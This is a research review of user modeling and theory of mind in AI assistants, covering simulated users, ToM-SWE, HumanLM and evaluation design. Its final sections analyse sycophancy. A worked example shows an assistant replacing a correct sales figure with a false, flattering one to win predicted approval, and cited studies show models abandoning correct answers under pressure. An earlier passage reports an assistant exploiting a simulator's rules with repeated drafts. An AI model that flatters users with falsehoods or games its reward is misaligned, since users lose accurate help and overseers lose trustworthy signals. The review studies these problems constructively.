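Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, object to training models to reproduce people's exact words, because the same person might express one opinion as "bad idea" or "not a good start". They trained Qwen3-8B to describe a person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating, and a language model scored each description for consistency with what the person actually wrote. The trained model reasoned about these states before writing a reply. In tests on real comments, reviews, emails and chats, another judge scored how well each generated reply matched the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative, 9.5 for the untrained model and 6.5 for a model trained to copy people's replies.

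This seems to contradict Gandhi and colleagues, who found that copying real lines helped and judges' rewards did harm. Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. Copying does well when measured by the probability of the exact words, while training on a judge's scores does well when another judge does the scoring. HumanLM also had a stronger judge in training, and it has some support from a study of 111 people. In that study, 55.9% found its replies to a Reddit post mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative.

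HumanLM's gain was smallest on people's messages to chatbots, the part of the test closest to an assistant's work, where it scored 6.08 and the best alternative scored 5.83. Both projects built models of users rather than assistants, so they don't show whether either kind of prediction makes an assistant more helpful.

### A second agent that studies the programmer

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses inferences about the user to guide an assistant's work. The system pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only studies the programmer. During a task, the coding agent can ask the second agent what the programmer is likely to want. The second agent searches its records and replies with advice, such as which software library the programmer prefers. After each session, it updates the records, which consist of full transcripts, notes on each session, and an overall profile of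 the programmer's habits.

Records like these can supply facts that a forecast can't. If the user in the temperature example had explained in an earlier project that −999 means the sensor was off, the second agent could find that explanation and the first program could be correct. CToM starts every conversation with no memory of the user.

The main test, Stateful SWE-bench, uses 500 real software issues, rewritten as vague requests. GPT-5 plays the developer, following one of 15 profiles that Zhou and colleagues drew from 453 real coding sessions. The agents can read 20 past sessions for each profile. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the pair resolved 59.7% of the issues, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent alone. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%, but its abstract and results section both give the higher figures.) The simulated developers' satisfaction rose from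 2.57 to 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Such a large gain is surprising, because the score depends only on whether the repaired software passes its tests. A preference for one library or for detailed notes on each change seldom affects that, and the past sessions are about other work. The way the simulated developers answer questions may explain the gain. Some answer only one question at a time and may refuse to answer if the agent asks too many at once. An agent that knows this from the records can still get the missing details, while one that doesn't may have to guess. This would also explain why the coding agent scored 51.9% by itself on Ambiguous SWE-bench, a similar test whose simulated users don't have these individual habits.

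The second agent also raised the score on that test, to 63.4%, even though it had no past sessions to learn from. Some of its benefit may therefore come from having another model analyze the request, rather than from knowledge of the user. Zhou and colleagues could separate the two effects by giving the second agent another developer's records, much as the smartwatch study included a control with the wrong person's rules.

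Zhou and colleagues did show that access to records of past sessions is not enough. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a coding agent that searched the records resolved 14.4% of the issues, compared with 18.7% without them. When a single agent using Claude Sonnet 4 had to both write the code and model the user, it resolved 27% in a trial of 100 issues. They think that managing so much material distracts an agent from the code. Adding a second agent to model the user cost about 17 cents on top of the $1.08 for a session. Using GPT-5 nano as the second agent cost 2 cents, and the pair still resolved 38% of the issues, again in a trial of 100.

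The simulated developers sometimes gave top ratings even when the software still didn't work. They did so in 44 of the pair's roughly 200 failures, or 21.5%, compared with 8.8% for the coding agent alone. Zhou and colleagues read all 44 and concluded that the agent hadn't misled anyone about the outcome and that the developers were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, though a developer who needs the bug fixed might give lower ratings.

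### What 17 developers accepted

Seventeen professional developers then used the system for three weeks on their own work. Over 209 sessions, the second agent made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74.1% of them outright and another 12.1% after changes, which gives the 86% in the paper's abstract. Suggestions did worst when the request was extremely vague. The agent's stated confidence was typically 90% to 95% for successful suggestions and often around 70% for failures, so it could probably have used its confidence to withhold some of the bad ones.

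This is better evidence than a simulated user's rating, but the study had no control group, and to protect privacy the researchers didn't collect the developers' code or conversations, so it can't show whether the suggestions improved the software or saved time. Many developers would also accept advice such as adding tests for a new function or keeping edits small from any source. As with CToM's forecasts, the researchers didn't compare the suggestions with stock advice. If developers accepted generic good advice 80% of the time, the profile would add little.

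One participant liked that the agent wrote out rules they had given it in earlier conversations. Remembering what users have said may be more reliable than inferring what they think, and it saves them from repeating themselves.

### When the user is wrong about the task

A profile of someone's goals and preferences helps less when they have misunderstood the task. In *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a home cook tries to make Chinese hot pot by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water, as one might with miso. The paste won't dissolve, and the cook thinks it needs more heat or stirring. InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it mix. GPT-5 explained that the paste belongs in a dipping sauce, not the broth.

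CToM's loop might have missed InternLM's mistake, because the cook shares the misunderstanding and could easily have replied with thanks. To catch the mistake, the assistant has to work out why the cook is stirring paste into water.

Ruan and colleagues built a test, SynchToM, from 390 such cases about personal preferences, education, culture and software. Each includes a request and up to ten turns of the user's behavior. The model under test has to explain the user's mistaken belief, describe the user and propose a solution. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scores the three parts separately against a checklist. The table shows GPT-5's scores out of 100.

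| Cases | Belief, no turns | Belief, ten turns | Solution, no turns | Solution, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42.2 | 61.3 | 38.8 | 81.0 |
| Culture | 70.8 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 73.0 |
| Software | 68.4 | 70.2 | 39.9 | 69.4 |
| Education | 58.7 | 64.6 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

Seeing more of the user's behavior improved the solutions much more than the explanations of the belief. On software, the solution score rose by almost 30 points and the belief score by less than 2. The extra turns probably helped there by revealing facts about the problem, such as which fixes had already failed.

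To test whether understanding the user matters, Ruan and colleagues gave three models the user's actual belief, the correct description of the user, or both. The models' solutions generally improved, and got worse when the information came from a different case. Ruan and colleagues conclude that a correct understanding of the user causes better solutions. But the user's belief often reveals much of the answer. Once a model is told that the cook has mistaken a dipping sauce for a stock cube, the right advice is obvious. The result shows how useful such knowledge would be to an assistant that had it, but doesn't show whether an assistant can infer it.

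Training a model to make the inference had a smaller effect. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 6,522 similar cases, basing 40% of the reward on the solution, 25% each on the belief and the description of the user, and 10% on correct formatting. When the model saw ten turns of behavior, training raised its solution scores by 2.4 to 6.2 points across the four kinds of case. Without any behavior to go on, its score on culture fell from 23.8 to 13.6. They compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so rewarding the solution alone might have worked as well.

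A language model also invented the beliefs and the behavior in every case, so a guess about a belief can be marked right or wrong. But real people's misunderstandings may be messier and leave fewer clues.

### Four techniques for better theory of mind

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four techniques for improving a model's theory of mind on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that they did little to make the models more helpful. Such techniques should make a model more helpful if understanding users makes assistants better.

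Two of the techniques change only the model's instructions. In Foresee and Reflect, a different method from Foresee and Act, the instructions are to consider what the user is trying to achieve, predict their follow-up questions and cover these in the answer. In perspective taking, they are to work out what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood before answering. When a simulated user wrote only that they had taken photos at an art gallery, the ordinary model offered to answer any questions, while the models with these instructions guessed what the user might want to know.

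The other two techniques train the model on short stories, one by having it copy correct answers and the other by reinforcement learning. In one story, a hotel worker puts a letter opener in a drawer and leaves, and a colleague moves it to a briefcase. The model has to work out where one of them thinks the other will look for it. Gong and colleagues replaced the main character's name with "I" to make the stories more like a conversation. They couldn't apply the reinforcement learning technique to GPT-4o.

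They then tested all the versions in conversation. In ChatBench, simulated users discuss exam questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the assistant. Two further tests, on counseling and emotional support, rate qualities such as listening, empathy, safety and ethics on a 10-point scale. The table gives the overall scores, with (+) or (−) marking a statistically significant change from the ordinary model. The last column gives ranks from a study with people, where lower is better.

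| Version | ChatBench (%) | Counseling | Emotional support | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 3.09 |
| Foresee and Reflect | 71.0 | 7.39 | 7.50 | 2.97 |
| Perspective taking | 69.9 | 7.49 (+) | 7.53 (+) | 2.88 |
| Copying story answers | 69.6 | 7.36 | 7.39 (−) | 2.98 |
| Reinforcement learning on stories | 70.8 | 7.38 | 7.39 (−) | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 7.37 | 7.36 | 2.53 |
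| Foresee and Reflect | 83.4 | 7.58 (+) | 7.54 (+) | 2.48 |
| Perspective taking | 82.6 | 7.58 (+) | 7.42 (+) | 2.43 |
| Copying story answers | 83.3 | 7.40 | 7.47 (+) | 2.56 |

None of the techniques significantly improved the ChatBench scores. The only significant change in any subject was a 6.6-point loss in physics for the Llama model that copied story answers. With 42 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two significant results, so this loss may not be a real effect.

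Gong and colleagues also used the coding and document tasks from CollabLLM and again found no significant gain. Most versions did slightly worse on code than the ordinary models. But these tests could only have detected large effects. With 100 coding tasks, the difference between two pass rates has a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 points, so a two-point gain would have been too small to detect.

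The emotional conversations went better, especially with GPT-4o. Foresee and Reflect improved its ratings for all seven qualities in both tests. Training Llama on stories lowered its ethics rating. With reinforcement learning, the rating fell from 5.85 to 5.50 in counseling and from 5.92 to 5.52 in emotional support, and it fell less when the model was trained to copy answers. Both kinds of training also slightly lowered Llama's safety rating in emotional support. GPT-4o's ethics and safety ratings did not fall significantly.

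### What 100 people preferred

Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people to talk about a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work or academic pressure. Each person had three exchanges with either the GPT-4o versions or the Llama versions. At each turn they ranked anonymous replies from every version, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

The average ranks were nearly equal. Kendall's W measures how far people agree on a ranking, from 0 for no agreement to 1 when everyone gives the same order. It was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions (p = 0.52) and 0.004 for the Llama versions (p = 0.94). If people had no shared preference, differences at least as large as these would appear in 52% and 94% of such studies. Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too small for people to notice, or that people wanted different things.

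The method would have missed some benefits because every version continued from the same favorite reply, so no version conducted a whole conversation. A reply that asked a good question would have had to be chosen immediately, before anyone could see how useful the answer was. The study also covered only emotional conversations, so it doesn't show how people would judge these techniques on programs or documents.

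### Why CToM could still work

These results don't refute CToM, because its training is much closer to its task. CToM's assistant practiced on users' replies to its own solutions, programs and documents, whereas Gong and colleagues' models practiced on stories about hidden objects. Foresee and Reflect is closer to CToM, since it predicts follow-up questions. But the model predicts them before writing an answer, so it has no draft to check, and its prediction is never corrected against a real reply. It also uses the prediction to add material, whereas CToM uses its predictions to find reasons to revise.

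The two experiments' results are consistent on programming tasks and Medium articles, which both drew from the same collections. On these, CToM had no clear advantage over plain GRPO when it wrote forecasts without being trained on the replies. Telling a model to think about the user seems to help little with this kind of work unless the model has also learned how users respond to it.

Gong and colleagues' results show that it is risky to judge an assistant by theory-of-mind tests. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's score on one story test from 60.5% to 80.6%, but the trained model solved slightly fewer problems on ChatBench and had the lowest ethics ratings of the five Llama versions. The GPT-4o results are weaker evidence because the techniques barely improved its theory of mind. The techniques added only 2 to 3 points on one story test, and perspective taking slightly lowered its score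 on another.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) points to one reason why high scores may not carry over. It separates questions about what a character knows from questions about what the character will do. Suppose a sealed carton of milk has gone sour and a shopper picks it up. A model may correctly answer that the shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that the shopper will put it back. On a test of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the resulting behavior only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%.

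When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its accuracy in predicting behavior rose to 63.2% without any training. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's accuracy in judging the behavior from 26.2% to 14.0%. So a model may correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to use that information, and help that improves one use of it can make another worse.

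An assistant that infers a user's beliefs therefore still has to predict what the user will do because of them. CToM trains that prediction directly, but the assistant's hidden plan covers only what the assistant doesn't know, and nothing requires it to write down what the user believes. Given the effect of the reminder, a simple experiment would be to have the assistant state the user's relevant beliefs immediately before each forecast. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the next reply is only one form of theory of mind. They propose adding models of personality and preferences, mainly to make the assistant friendlier and more attentive, but these wouldn't help the cook with the sesame paste.

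## Whether simulated users stand in for real people

None of CToM's published results involve a real user. During training, Qwen3-32B plays the user: it answers the assistant's questions, objects to its drafts, and writes the replies the assistant is trained to predict. Qwen3-32B also plays the user in the test, though the tasks are new to the assistant. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, comes from the same family of models. Training like this could produce an assistant that predicts Qwen3-32B's replies very well but is no better at working with people.

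Some of the results depend more than others on whether simulated users behave like real people. A program that passes its unit tests works no matter who asked for it, though the feedback that led to it may have been unusually good. The results on forecast accuracy and user effort depend directly on the simulator. User effort, for example, is measured by the number of replies Qwen3-32B wrote.

### Rules an assistant can learn

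The simulator has fixed written instructions for each kind of work. In mathematics, it plays an expert who wants the answer quickly. In coding, it answers every part of a question, never contradicts its specification, and doesn't ask for optional improvements. In writing, it replies in at most two sentences and names one fault in each draft.

An assistant can learn to exploit such rules. The simulated writing user names only one fault at a time, so the assistant gains from showing draft after draft. Without the effort penalty, it did so until the turn limit in every conversation. An author who listed every fault at once would not need most of those drafts. The simulated mathematics user is even less realistic, because it already has the answer.

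The shared model family may matter too. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were presumably trained on much of the same text, which could make it easier for the smaller model, the assistant, to learn to predict the replies of the larger one, the simulator. But the assistant didn't predict those replies well before training, when its forecasts shared few words with them.

### What people do differently

Several experiments have given people and simulators the same tasks. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) recruited 107 people to work with nine language models on competition mathematics or on documents such as emails and blog posts. The 909 resulting conversations averaged about seven turns and more than 20 minutes. GPT-4o then played the user. People averaged 15.5 words per message in mathematics and 33 on documents, while GPT-4o averaged 88 and 78. GPT-4o was also more polite, spelled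 out its reasoning, and had trouble imitating details such as grammar mistakes.

CToM's simulator avoids the wordiness, with replies of about 40 tokens in mathematics and 22 in writing. But simulated users also differ from real ones in other ways. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests. The people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The table compares the people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

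| Share of the user's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These figures come from matching words and phrases, so they are approximate. People were often vague, opening with requests such as "I need help with a return", whereas simulators tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once. People were also less patient. When the agent got something wrong, some called it ridiculous, while simulators often tried another approach.

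The last row of the table is weak evidence that simulators change their minds more than people do, because the participants had a task sheet with a fixed goal and so had little reason to change theirs. People do change direction in ordinary chats. In one example from a later experiment on user simulators, the real person moved on to a new topic, while all five models playing that person kept discussing the previous answer. CToM's simulated coding user can't change its mind, because its instructions forbid contradicting what it has already said.

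People also make mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and found that the user was the main cause of 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the human errors probably came from misreading the task sheet, which an actual customer wouldn't need. Even so, an assistant that has worked only with users who know exactly what they want has had little practice in catching users' mistakes.

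Finally, simulated users often fail to leave a conversation when real people would. *Flipping the Dialogue* tested whether models could tell when a real user had ended a conversation. Ordinary assistants playing the user had F1 scores of about 15 out of 100 at best, because they nearly always carried on. CToM's mathematics user cannot leave, and its coding and writing users leave only after the assistant submits its final version, so neither training nor testing includes a user who gives up after two bad drafts. The only substitute is the reward's small penalty for effort, which is far too small to reflect the harm of losing a user.

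### Whether the differences change the scores

Simulated users are usually easier for an agent to work with than real people. In the τ-bench comparison, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Its success rate also varied when Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference of nearly nine points is larger than any gain CToM got from prediction supervision.

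The comparison by difficulty is harder to interpret. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. But the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated scores. If the agent failed a task five times partly through bad luck, it would tend to do better in any new trial, even with the same simulator, so some of the gap between the simulated and human results is probably an artefact.

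The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between its success with simulated users and with real ones, averaged across difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

A simulated user spoils a comparison between two assistants if it favours one of them. Being an easy user doesn't necessarily spoil it, since that may help both equally. SimulatorArena provides some evidence on this. Dou and colleagues sorted conversations into 27 groups, by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, and compared the average ratings from conversations with people and with simulators. In mathematics, the rank correlation was 0.61 with a plain simulator and 0.77 when the simulator had a profile of the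 user's habits, such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. For documents, profiles raised it from 0.55 to 0.70. A simulated conversation with these profiles cost at most 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for one with a person.

This is encouraging for choosing between quite different models, but it doesn't show that simulated users can stand in for real people when testing CToM. The profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulator was trying to reproduce, and a developer testing a new assistant has no such conversations yet. The nine assistants also varied a lot in quality, whereas CToM's ablations are versions of one small model and often differ by only a few points. In document writing, people rated all but two weak assistants about the same, so part of the correlation may come from those two.

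People also varied more than a single simulated persona would suggest. In 12 of the 34 pairs (35.3%) where both people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer.

Simulators are even less reliable when they rate an assistant. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the τ-bench agent higher than people did, by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human it seemed. This casts some doubt on ToM-SWE's satisfaction scores, which GPT-5 gave while playing the developer.

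### Simulators that learn from people

One remedy is to train the simulator on what people write. *Flipping the Dialogue* did this by training UserLM-8b on the user's side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The model scored 63.5 on recognizing when a conversation was over. It also stayed in the role of the user better than GPT-4o did. When the assistant asked the simulated user to answer its own question, UserLM-8b avoided answering in 94% of cases, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

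GPT-4o scored 57.4% on 65 mathematics and coding tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. *Flipping the Dialogue* treats the lower score as more realistic. That may be right, but no people attempted the tasks. UserLM-8b also gave the assistant less of the necessary information (about 76%, compared with 85% for GPT-4o) and added far more demands of its own, such as a new name for the function. An assistant can fail for those reasons even if the simulated user writes just like a person.

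UserLM-8b did poorly in the τ-bench comparison. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. When they compared one group of people with another, the score was 92.7. The best simulator scored 76.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and UserLM-8b 62.0. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think that such specialized models can't follow complicated role-play instructions well enough. This would be a serious problem for CToM, whose simulated user has to answer questions accurately from a detailed specification.

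Better instructions alone don't seem to be enough. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, it behaved more like a person in some ways, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, changed the goal of the training. Earlier methods, including those of Gandhi and colleagues and HumanLM, trained a simulator to match what a person wrote. The new method, Turing-RL, instead rewards it for being hard to tell apart from that person. A judge model reads the person's earlier messages and two replies to the same conversation, one real and one generated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if it thinks the first is clearly the real one, to 7, if it thinks the generated one is. The reward is

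$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

A score of 4 means that the judge can't tell the model from a person, and the reward is 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The reward is capped because a model can learn to seem more human than people do by exaggerating whatever the judge takes as a sign of a human writer. Wang and colleagues saw this happen in early trials.

The simulator was Qwen3-8B. It was first trained to copy real messages, along with reasoning that might have led to them, and then trained with GRPO on this reward. A much larger Qwen model was the judge. One version of the simulator learned from conversations between people and chatbots, and another from Reddit discussions.

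Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. A perfect simulator would win half the time.

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying real messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarded for matching the real message's content | 50% | 52% |
| Then rewarded for passing as the person (Turing-RL) | 57% | 50% |

The 95% margins are about five or six points. Turing-RL clearly did better than the other two on chatbot conversations, but on Reddit it was no better than matching content. Its 57% is also above the ideal 50%, so the model may exaggerate a little even with the cap. Most readers were worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at spotting the real message, so fooling them is a fairly weak test.

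A simulator can also pass as a person without predicting what that person would say. In one of the paper's tests on chatbot conversations, Turing-RL's messages scored only 4.7 out of 100 for matching the content of the real ones. This may be fine for training an assistant, which needs practice with plausible users rather than exact copies of particular ones. But the low score suggests that CToM's forecasts would be much less accurate with a realistic simulator, just as models struggled to predict the real people in Jin and colleagues' conversations.

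Wang and colleagues also haven't shown that Turing-RL can simulate a user with a task to finish. On customer-service style dialogues, the chat-trained version still sounded more human than the two alternatives, but they didn't measure whether it achieved the customer's goal. They say collaborative problem-solving still needs testing, and they haven't used the simulator to train an assistant.

### What a more realistic simulator does for the assistant

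The experiment by Suh and colleagues is the closest existing model for a proper test of CToM. They trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulator they practised with. People had no preference between the copy trained with a role-playing simulator and the untrained assistant. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the role-play copy.

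They also tested each copy with simulators not used in its training. The table shows how much higher two of the copies scored than the untrained assistant, on a 100-point scale.

| User in the test | Trained with role-play | Trained with human-data simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | +20.0 | +20.2 |
| Human-data simulator | +12.0 | +21.6 |
| Second human-data simulator, new to both | +11.9 | +21.7 |

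The role-play copy lost about two fifths of its gain when tested with an unfamiliar simulated user, which suggests it had partly learned its simulator's habits. It still appeared 12 points better than the untrained assistant, though people saw no improvement. A test with an unfamiliar simulator can therefore reveal a problem without showing its full extent. Part of the remaining 12 points may come from the judges, because the language models that provided the training rewards also scored this test. This is less of a concern for CToM, which is scored with unit tests and reference answers.

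Larger simulators produced better assistants when they were trained on human data but not when they only role-played, so replacing Qwen3-32B with a stronger model might not make CToM's training more realistic. The type of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference on mathematics and coding questions, perhaps because success on those depends mostly on problem-solving. CToM's mathematics and coding scores may therefore carry over better to real users than its writing scores, though Suh and colleagues' assistants didn't have to forecast anything.

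*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) provides similar evidence. Assistants met more of the requirements on a checklist when they were trained with simulators that supply a reward as well as the user's replies than when they were trained with ordinary prompted simulators. But the checklist doesn't measure whether people would find those assistants easier to work with.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

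Zeng and colleagues want a study with people to establish whether the assistant can predict their replies, whether it keeps its task scores, and whether people prefer it. Comparing CToM with an ordinary assistant would answer the last two questions but wouldn't show why it did better or worse. The more informative comparison is between CToM and the ablation without prediction supervision, which has the same instructions and the same hidden loop. If $S_1(U)$ and $S_0(U)$ are their average scores with a kind of user $U$, the gain from prediction supervision is

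$$\Delta(U) = S_1(U) - S_0(U).$$

In coding with the original simulator, the difference between the two versions' scores, $\Delta$, is 4.1 points. A more helpful user might raise both scores, but $\Delta$ changes only if one version benefits more than the other.

Researchers could first measure $\Delta$ with unfamiliar simulators, without further training. Changing the simulator's model and rules separately would help distinguish between explanations of the results. One simulator could follow the original rules but use a model from another company. Another could use Qwen3-32B with different rules, for example by playing a mathematics user who doesn't have the answer, or an author who lists several faults at once and accepts a good draft.

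| What prediction supervision mainly taught | New model, same rules | Same model, new rules | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B's wording and habits | Gain shrinks | Gain mostly stays | Gain shrinks |
| The rules in its instructions | Gain stays | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks |
| What users commonly need | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |

The real pattern would probably be a mixture. Each version would need several training runs, and the researchers should judge the forecasts by whether they predict objections correctly, rather than by lexical F1.

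The second stage would use people. No existing study can take its place, because the 201 writers in CollabLLM's study used an assistant that makes no forecasts, and the models that 100 people ranked for Gong and colleagues were not trained on users' replies. Participants should bring their own work, such as a letter they need to write, so that they have real preferences and can change their minds. Each should have a whole conversation with one randomly chosen version of the assistant and be free to stop at any time. Judges could then rate the documents without knowing which version produced them.

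People can't easily say how they would have replied to a draft they never saw, so perhaps one time in ten when it predicts a complaint, the assistant could show the draft anyway. The person's reply would show whether the prediction was right. Comparing these cases with similar ones in which the assistant did revise would show whether the hidden revisions help real users. None of the CToM experiments can establish this.

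Such a study could measure user effort cheaply. On writing tasks, prediction supervision saved 0.8 replies per conversation with the simulator. If the number of replies from real people had a standard deviation of 2, about 100 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that saving. At SimulatorArena's cost of $6.50 per document, the 200 documents would cost about $1,300. A small gain in quality would be much harder to detect. If the share of people who ended up with a working program rose from 50% to 54%, the study would need about 2,400 people per version, and programmers would cost more per person.

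The researchers would also have to ask people why they stopped replying, because fewer replies could mean either that the assistant had anticipated what they wanted or that they had given up on it.

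## Whether anticipating approval makes answers better or only more agreeable

People also stop objecting when an assistant tells them what they want to hear. An assistant that revises its answer until it predicts the user will be satisfied might therefore learn to agree with and flatter users instead of helping them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Suppose a manager writes, "Sales fell 50% in spring and rose 50% in autumn, so we're back where we started. Write one sentence for the board." The manager is wrong, because sales of 100 would have fallen to 50 and then risen only to 75. The assistant first drafts a correct sentence, "Sales ended the year 25% below their starting level." It then predicts that the manager will reply, "That's wrong, they went down 50% and then up 50%." Because the predicted reply contains the word "wrong," the assistant changes its draft to "Sales had fully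 recovered by the end of the year." It now predicts the reply "Perfect, thanks," so it sends the manager the false sentence.

Both forecasts could be perfectly accurate, so better forecasting wouldn't prevent this. The same predicted complaint could have led to a better answer if the assistant had kept the 25% figure and added the calculation. CToM's loop would accept either revision, because its classifier never checks the answer. The outcome depends on how the model responds to an objection, and models often give way. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly argue for wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Under this pressure, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions and 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy first and change position only for new evidence or a valid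 reason. A predicted objection may well have a similar effect, since CToM's model responds to it as if the user had sent it.

### What mistaken users say

How often this would happen depends on how people react to being corrected. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A language model judged whether the assistant was right and whether the user pushed back in the next message. Pushing back meant doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said, or insisting on the original position. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, wrote its own reply at the same point in each conversation. The table shows how often the real users and GPT-6 Luna pushed back.

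| What the assistant did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged a mistaken position | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged a correct position | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct position | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed a mistaken position | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users who were mistaken objected more often when the assistant corrected them (19.3%) than when it endorsed their mistake (12.2%). An assistant that predicted these users accurately would therefore revise its true answers more often than its false ones. With GPT-6 Luna as the simulator, the order is reversed, because it tends to dispute whatever it considers false, even the position it is supposed to hold. In one conversation about black holes, the assistant endorsed a user's faulty argument. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator explained what was wrong with it.

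The comparison for real users is rough because the assistant's responses weren't assigned at random, so the users it challenged may differ in other ways from those it endorsed. When a second model relabelled some of the challenges, real users pushed back against only 13.8% of the correct ones, which would nearly close the gap. Two Claude models that played the user also reacted to disagreement about as much as real people did, so not all simulators have this problem. The labels also affect how well an objection indicates that the assistant was wrong. With the first set, GPT-6 Luna's objections to a challenge were a much better sign of an error than real users' objections. With the second, GPT-6 Luna and real users both objected about twice as often when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

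### What the task score protects against

CToM has a good defense against part of this objection because it rewards the assistant for the finished work, not for expecting or receiving approval. If a test checked the manager's sentence against the true sales figure, the flattering version would score zero, and training would make it less likely. In CToM's mathematics tasks the user knows the right answer, and in its programming tasks unit tests check the code, so the assistant can't raise its task score in either setting by pleasing the user with a wrong result.

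But the defense works only for situations that come up in training, and CToM's simulated users are almost never wrong about their own task. Accepting their complaints is therefore nearly always right, so the assistant has little chance to learn when to stand by its answer. CToM's gain in mathematics seems to come from the assistant correcting its answers after the user objects. If a student is sure of a wrong answer, the same habit could lead the assistant to abandon a right one. Training on real users' replies would not fix this by itself, because prediction supervision would teach the assistant to expect mistaken complaints as well as valid ones.

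The defense also requires a result that someone can check. CToM's writing score can be computed only because each request comes from a published article, which serves as the reference answer. Even that score measures shared wording, so a false sentence could lower it very little. People who ask for advice or a cover letter have no reference answer to provide. A developer training on such conversations would probably use the easiest signal to collect, which is whether users liked the answer.

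### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that signal is the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually rate answers right after the conversation, when they can only guess how well the advice will turn out. An assistant can therefore earn a good rating by making them too optimistic. RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) first simulates what the user does with the advice and how it turns out, then asks for a rating.

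To write the difference down, let $s$ be the facts that matter, such as what each product can do, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation. The value of the user's decision is $U(s, z)$, since the decision depends on the state of mind and its result depends on the facts. The two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s, z)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s, z)\right],$$

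where $b$ is what the user believes about the facts and $P$ is a prediction of the facts that doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user. The assistant's words can affect the user's decision in both cases. Only in foresight can they also change the facts by which the user judges that decision.

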